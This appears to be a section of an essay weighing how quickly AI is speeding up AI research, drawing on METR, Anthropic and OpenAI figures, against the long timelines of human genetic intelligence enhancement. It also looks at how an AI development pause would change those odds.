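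AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Employees in informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main estimate.

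Anthropic estimated in September that its AI model, Claude, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier internal test in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step at difficult points 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

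OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows more uneven progress. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that AI agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent. In October the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models, and people remained central. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures like these that AI does far worse on messy real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. If so, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend give dates that are too early, though doubling the success rate in seven months is still fast progress.

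In the illustrative race between AGI and safety, doubling researchers' intelligence multiplied the speed of capabilities research by 1.87. AI tools seem to have given Anthropic about the same speedup within a year, without any cognitive enhancement. The race also depends on how these tools affect safety research. OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, though the extra effort may or may not have improved results.

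Forecasts now range from months to decades. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, provided AI development continued unchecked. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle, most of whom still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than months. The superforecasters, who have underestimated AI before, give a median of 2047 for AGI if it comes this century.

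### The two clocks

Choosing an embryo today would probably add about four IQ points, and the child, born next year, would turn 20 in 2047. A gain of 50 points would need technology that doesn't exist yet. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic amplification technically possible in five to ten years. The first children would then be born between about 2032 and 2037 and turn 20 in the 2050s. A sceptical commenter guessed 50 years, arguing that regulators would want one lightly modified generation to grow up healthy before they allowed larger changes.

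Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ* that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but thinks nobody should be more than about 80 percent sure that it will. *FAQ* argues that current AI systems got most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and remain far behind people at learning from few examples and forming good new concepts. It also argues that using AI to write code wouldn't speed up the most important research, because that research isn't limited by coding.

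The argument has weakened. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on copying a human answer, and Anthropic's acceleration, if METR is right, shows that AI already speeds up the whole process of improving models, not just writing code. Some uncertainty remains because models still do worst where nobody can check the work. If AGI requires an idea that nobody can check, it could take a long time.

Even a small chance that AGI is a long way off gives enhancement some value. *FAQ* supposes that AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The chance that it first arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is then 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. If something would save the world in year 50, bringing it forward to year 40 removes that risk. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, the benefit is about 1 percentage point, which Benson-Tilsen still considers well worthwhile.

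These figures assume that AGI is fatal whenever it comes too early and that enhanced people, once ready, are certain to prevent the catastrophe. If they had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, 5 points would become 1. The figures also leave out any risk that enhancement itself adds. The assumed 10 percent yearly chance of AGI, which makes it as likely as not within seven years, is low by the standards of the forecasters who now expect it in 2027.

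### With a long pause and without one

Suppose the first strongly enhanced researchers could start work in 2050. The table gives the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then, both with no pause and with a fully effective 15-year pause.

| Chance of AGI in each year without a pause | No pause | 15-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 63% |
| 10% | 8% | 39% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 13% |

People who think AGI is near should therefore see genetic enhancement as relevant only if a pause covers most of the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares are consistent on this point, since they would shut down AI development first. Without a pause, debiasing training, forecasting practice, and AI systems that look for flaws in plans could still help by improving the judgement of adults who already build or govern AI. The effects are modest and mostly untested on decisions of this kind, and better judgement won't stop these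 people if they race because they want to win. But few people need these methods, so they are much easier to get adopted than a method meant to change the distribution of IQ, and they are less likely to speed up research in general.

A long pause would make genetic amplification a serious option and the worry about raising IQ alone easier to address. Researchers would have time to develop tests of judgement as quick and reliable as IQ tests, look for the genes and teaching methods that affect judgement, and see how the first moderately enhanced children turned out before going further. Benson-Tilsen questions the point of a pause that nobody uses to find a lasting way out, and compares pausing alone to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. A commenter on *New cause area* preferred to build a safe AI first and then use it to develop enhancement quickly and safely, but that works only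 if unenhanced people can make the AI safe.

Starting the biological research now would make a future pause more useful, since a year saved in the laboratory helps as much as a year added to the pause. This research has little funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for all kinds of human self-enhancement. That is at most a fiftieth of Benson-Tilsen's lowest cost estimate for a fast programme.
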